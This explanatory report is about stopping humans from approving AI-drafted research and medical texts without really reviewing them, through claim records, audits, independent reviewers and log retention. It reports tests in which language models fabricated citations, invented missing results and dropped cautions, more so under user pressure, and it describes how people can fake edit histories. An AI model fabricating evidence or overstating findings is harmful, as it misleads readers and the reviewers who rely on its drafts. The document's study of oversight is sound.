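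Version histories are fairly easy to manipulate. An author can paste a chatbot's finished text into a blank document so that it looks like her own first draft. She can also ask the chatbot for a deliberately flawed early version and then "correct" it. A record on the publisher's own server is harder to fake than a file on the author's laptop, though the publisher could alter it. It is unclear how often anyone fakes these records. Doing so is riskier than skipping a review, because an editor who invented a history of corrections cannot call it an honest mistake, as she could a missed error.

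## Preventing approval without review

Edit histories and test scores reveal approval without review only after it has happened. Organisations can make it rarer by giving reviewers the evidence, time and power they need, and by keeping records that an outsider can check. Most of the designs researchers proposed in 2026 are largely untested, so the main argument for them is how earlier safeguards failed.

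### Sending the evidence with the draft

The easiest measure is to send signatories the evidence along with the draft. For a company's trial report, that means the protocol, the analysis plan and the patient data. For an AI-written review article, it means every cited study, a list of the studies the AI system found but left out, and the prompts.

A prompt can set a conclusion before anyone looks at the evidence. Wyeth's writer had instructions to explain why progestins might not cause breast cancer, and readers of the article could not see those instructions. If someone prompts a chatbot to defend a drug, a signatory who receives the prompt can at least ask why.

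Signatories will need the cited studies even if AI systems stop inventing references. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from AI search tools built for academic work. These tools almost never invent a reference, because they retrieve real papers and check each citation with ordinary code. But they sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it does not support, and a signatory can find this out only by reading the paper.

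Patient data cost more to share than published articles because someone has to protect patients' privacy and make the files usable. Access also becomes a formality if the signatory receives 200 files and opens none. One remedy is to have her read the main studies and write down a tentative conclusion before she sees the draft. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice if they first had to make a preliminary decision themselves. Likewise, a reviewer who has already formed a view of the evidence should more easily notice where a draft departs from that view.

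### Linking each claim to its source

A claim record shows which source supports each statement and who confirmed it. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes instructions that have an ordinary chatbot keep such a record while it drafts a scientific paper. The chatbot labels each claim as a supported fact, an inference, an assumption or a gap. The record contains the claim's exact wording, its source or data file, the role of the person who approved or rejected it, the time, and any later changes. The paper's owner, a human author, has to approve the work at eight points, from the choice of topic to the final release. Some problems block further progress, such as a number that nobody can trace to data.

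Jha and colleagues tested a shortened version of the drafting rules on two OpenAI models. In the main test, they gave each model four real papers and asked for a literature review on six topics, with at least one citation per topic. The papers covered only four of the topics, so an honest draft had to leave gaps for the other two. Without the rules, GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 of its 135 citations. The weaker GPT-4o mini fabricated none, but it filled the gaps with confident, uncited prose. With the rules, neither model fabricated a citation, and together they marked 88 of 90 gaps.

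Two further tests used invented data. In one, the researchers asked the model for results that the data did not contain. In the other, they asked it to make a cautious paragraph more compelling.

| | GPT-4o mini, no rules | GPT-4o mini, with rules | GPT-5.2, no rules | GPT-5.2, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that were fabricated | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Missing results replaced by an invented number | 100% | 27% | 73% | 0% |
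| Revisions that overstated a finding or dropped a caution | 100% | 63% | 100% | 60% |

The rules therefore worked much better against invented evidence than against exaggeration. They were also less effective under pressure. When a user insisted that the editor would not accept gaps, GPT-4o mini filled 26 of 36 with fabricated or unapproved citations, and GPT-5.2 filled 2 of 24. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

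These tests measured what the AI wrote, but not how carefully the owner checked it or how long that took. An owner could approve every claim without opening a source. Jha and colleagues used Paper Pilot to write their own paper and published a summary of the log, which lists the owner's input for one section as "Continue command". They state that they reviewed all the claims before publication, so the entry does not prove that anyone skipped a review. But a log full of such entries would be poor evidence that the owner had reviewed the claims.

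Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, want authors to preserve a record of the AI's work as well: the model's name and settings, the prompts, the outputs and a trace of human edits. A peer reviewer might see a summary, while a trusted auditor could read the logs with confidential details removed. The record includes hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. An author could still doctor a log before computing its hash, so the hash is more useful if a journal or archive receives it as soon as the work is done.

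Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme would create more work for authors and editors, and that nobody has studied whether reviewers find the packages useful. Their sample summary card lists the AI's settings in detail but covers the human checking in one sentence: "All interpretations, claims, and references were verified by the authors." An author who had checked nothing could write the same sentence. If the record named who checked each claim, a dishonest author would at least have to write a false entry for every unchecked claim.

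### Registering AI authors

Vidal and Monperrus (2026), in *AICID*, propose a registered identifier for each AI system that writes research papers. They had helped to invent Rachel So and knew how easily an editor could mistake an AI system for a person. Each identifier would link to at least one human operator's ORCID, a standard researcher identifier. Anyone could look up the AI's model and version and who operates it. A reader who found fabricated data would know whom to ask, and a journal's software could recognise an AI author automatically.

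Vidal and Monperrus have built an early prototype and suggest that a nonprofit funded by membership fees should run the registry. Registering would take an operator little effort, but an operator who wanted to hide the AI's role would not register the AI. Journals generally do not accept AI authors, so AI-written papers usually arrive under a human name, and journals could not use the identifier to detect them. The link to a person may also be weak, because a researcher can obtain an ORCID by confirming an email address, and Vidal and Monperrus note that AI identities have obtained identifiers from existing systems.

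Even a genuine identifier only establishes who is responsible. One operator might register fifty AI authors and read none of their papers.

### Limiting how much one person approves

An employer can estimate how long a proper check takes and limit approvals accordingly. If a report needs two hours, one person can check about four in an eight-hour day. Checking 60 AI-drafted reports a day would then take 15 reviewers. The employer can hire them, publish fewer reports or accept weaker checks, but the first two options would cancel much of the savings expected from AI.

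Matching the amount of review to the risk reduces the workload. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends more human involvement when the stakes are higher, such as direct involvement in decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable groups. A health publisher could check every sentence about drug doses and only a sample of its notices about clinic hours. But a manager facing a deadline may classify awkward texts as low-risk, so someone without one should set the categories.

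Before spending time on a text, reviewers can also ask for signs that someone has checked it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) examines AI-written contributions to software projects, where polished code no longer shows that the contributor understands it. It argues that reviewers look for evidence of human accountability before they begin a long review. An editor could return an AI-drafted article submitted without a claim record. This would save her time, though the contributor could have a chatbot produce the record too.

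The shortage of checking time is a central concern of Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Guarantee*, an open letter that 36 early-career geoscientists published in November. They argue that AI can produce plausible science faster than researchers can verify it, and that new rules will work only if careful checking helps a scientist's career. By a "human guarantee" they mean critical human oversight together with accountability for scientific claims, whether or not AI helped to produce them. Four of their ten recommendations bear directly on review:

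- For scientifically important uses of AI, authors should state which tools they used, what the tools did and how someone checked the output. Editors should examine riskier methods more closely.
- Journals should ask for data, code and validation tests, and for the prompts and settings behind AI-assisted results.
- Peer reviewers should get time within their normal workload, with payment or career credit whether they recommend acceptance or rejection.
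- Examiners and appointment panels should question candidates in person about their work, including how they check AI output.

The other six concern fair access to AI tools, simpler submission procedures, mentoring, stable research funding, more scientific discussion, and explaining to the public why expertise matters.

Zaccagnino and colleagues neither test these proposals nor estimate their cost. As early-career researchers, they would also benefit if universities gave less weight to publication counts. But their point about incentives fits the earlier cases, since neither Wyeth's authors nor CNET's owner had much to gain from slow checking. Paid reviewing time could also become a formality. If a university gives a lecturer ten hours for reviewing but still promotes people for publishing the most papers, she has a reason to spend those hours on her own papers.

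### Reviewers who can refuse

Paper Pilot leaves every final decision to the manuscript's owner, who usually wants to publish it, whereas an independent reviewer has no stake in whether it is published. Zaccagnino and colleagues want journals to verify that reviewers are independent and require them to declare conflicts of interest.

David Gross's committee found faults in OpenAI's Yang–Mills submission, which is some evidence that outsiders help. But that review took five experts, and few publishers could arrange one like it for an ordinary article.

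A reviewer's refusal achieves little if the publisher can quietly ask someone else. Wyeth believed that after an author had changed a draft, it could still offer the unchanged version to new authors. A refusal and the reasons for it should therefore stay attached to the draft, so that the next reviewer sees them. A publisher could still stop hiring people who refuse. It would have less influence over reviewers if a learned society or another outside body chose them and paid them the same fee whether they approved or refused.

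### Audits, penalties and stored logs

Random audits make it risky to skip a review even when the text contains no obvious error. If an outside body examines 2% of approved texts each year, someone who approves 500 texts without reading them will almost certainly have at least one selected, while someone who approves 20 has about a one-in-three chance. The auditor could read the claim record, open a few sources and question the reviewer while she still remembers the text.

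The preprint server arXiv has introduced a serious penalty, but without random audits. Authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an AI system wrote, according to an announcement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section (reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). Such evidence includes references to papers that do not exist and comments the AI left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept each of their papers before they can post it on arXiv (Research Information).

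This high standard of proof protects honest authors, but it catches mostly careless ones. An author can delete the AI's comments and confirm that every reference exists without reading any of them. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale. Random audits could catch authors who remove such evidence, but they require money and trained staff. They would also become a formality if auditors only confirmed that each publisher had a review policy.

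Inquiries need documents, sometimes many years after publication. The evidence about Wyeth emerged four to eleven years after the articles appeared, and the emails about the glyphosate review emerged after seventeen. A publisher that deleted its AI logs after three years would have had none to produce in either case. Storing logs is cheap, but they may contain patients' details or a journalist's sources, and future plaintiffs could use them against the organisation. Staff may also draft in private accounts that their employer does not record. A rule on keeping logs therefore needs a penalty for missing ones.

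### Can requiring oversight do harm?

Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, such as the scores American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. He found that the policies assumed people could oversee the algorithms, although most research suggests they cannot do so reliably. He argues that the policies also do harm, because the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look safe enough to adopt.

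One of his examples is a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. The court doubted the accuracy and fairness of a risk score called COMPAS, but it let judges use the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green argues that judges often use their discretion to override such scores in harsher and racially biased ways. In his view, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all.

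A promise of careful editing could similarly excuse publishing drafts from an unreliable AI system. Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that people can oversee it, and then to win approval from the public or an elected body. Before launching AI-written articles, a publisher could likewise test its reviewers with planted errors and abandon the plan if they miss too many.

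Who gets the blame is a separate concern. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator for failures the operator had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. News reports concentrated on the operators' mistakes, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters. An editor who must approve sixty AI-written articles in a shift is in a similar position. If one contains a dangerous error, the publisher can dismiss her without changing the AI system or the workload. The comparison fits Wyeth's guest authors less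 well, because they could have refused to sign and they gained a publication.

### Replies to Green and Elish

Much of the research behind Green's first criticism concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge cannot look up. A reviewer can often compare a sentence with its source, so people may be better at overseeing texts than risk scores, at least when the evidence is available. Omissions remain harder to catch. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, though he doubts that training can eliminate automation bias.

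*Keeping an Eye on AI* also accepts that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but concludes that organisations should improve the design. It recommends assigning oversight to particular people and dividing it into layers. One person corrects individual outputs, another looks for patterns across many and can have the system changed, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties. An editor who keeps finding wrong drug doses would then have a colleague with the authority to withdraw the AI tool. This is a sensible answer to both critics, but organisations still have to test the framework.

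Warning reviewers about their own bias is a weaker response, because a warning does not give a hurried editor more time. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

Elish shows that operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and people blamed the manufacturer's software. The public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries had found the fault. Good records could protect an editor in the same way, by showing how many articles her employer sent her in a day.

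Green thinks operators should still be accountable when they could reasonably have been expected to do the job. By that standard, a publisher that gives an editor eight minutes to check a text should answer for the errors in it, but an editor who has two hours and all the sources and still signs without reading should answer for them herself.

### A medical review from prompt to publication

Suppose a medical society commissions a review of treatments for hot flashes, the subject of the article that Gloria Bachmann signed for Wyeth. An AI system will write the draft. The lead author, a gynaecologist, acts as guarantor, and the second author is a statistician.

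*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) recommends deciding which judgements need a clear human owner. Here the gynaecologist decides which treatments to compare and what to recommend, and the statistician decides how strong the evidence is. The journal keeps the records on its own server.

| Stage | Who does what | What the journal keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | The society sets the question and pays the costs. Makers of the treatments take no part. | The contract and declarations of interests |
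| Reading | The gynaecologist reads the ten main trials and writes a tentative conclusion. | Her dated notes |
| Prompt | The gynaecologist tells the AI what to compare, to cite only papers it has retrieved, and to mark gaps. | Prompts, model version, search results and first draft |
| Selection check | The statistician reads a random 100 of the 1,000 studies that the AI rejected. | Her decision on each study |
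| Claim check | The authors divide the draft's 150 claims and compare each with its source. | The claim, source passage, checker, time and any correction |
| Independent review | The journal pays an outside specialist, who sees all the records and can block publication. | Her report, even if she refuses |
| Approval | Both authors approve the final text. Any later change to a claim goes back to its checker. | The approved file, its hash and the date |
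| Publication | The journal prints who wrote the prompts, who checked the claims and who paid. | All the records, for at least 20 years |
| Audit | An outside body may select the article at random and recheck some claims. | The auditor's findings |

In the claim check, the statistician might find the sentence "Drug X does not reduce hot flashes". The cited trial had only 40 patients and could not rule out a useful benefit, so she changes the sentence to reflect that. The record then contains both versions, the relevant passage and her name, which is much better evidence of a review than a signature.

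The selection check is meant to catch omissions. Zaccagnino and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers using AI to detect earthquakes also inspect recordings in which the system found nothing. If the AI wrongly rejected 30 of the 1,000 studies, the statistician's sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If it wrongly rejected only three, the chance is about 27%. Since one of those three could be a major trial, the gynaecologist should also compare the included studies with trial registries and with the trials she already knows.

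The reading might take ten hours and the selection check a little over three. Checking the 150 claims at four minutes each takes another ten hours, and the outside specialist might need a full day. The total is about 31 hours, or four working days, for a draft that the AI produced in minutes. That much review would be excessive for a notice about clinic hours, but it is reasonable for an article that doctors may use to choose treatments.

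The authors could still complete these steps without properly reviewing the paper. If they approved 150 claims in ten minutes, the recorded times would show it. A gynaecologist who secretly took her prompts from a hormone manufacturer would be harder to catch, but she would have to invent her reading notes and make a false declaration of interests. The journal would still have the notes and the declaration if the company's emails came to light years later.
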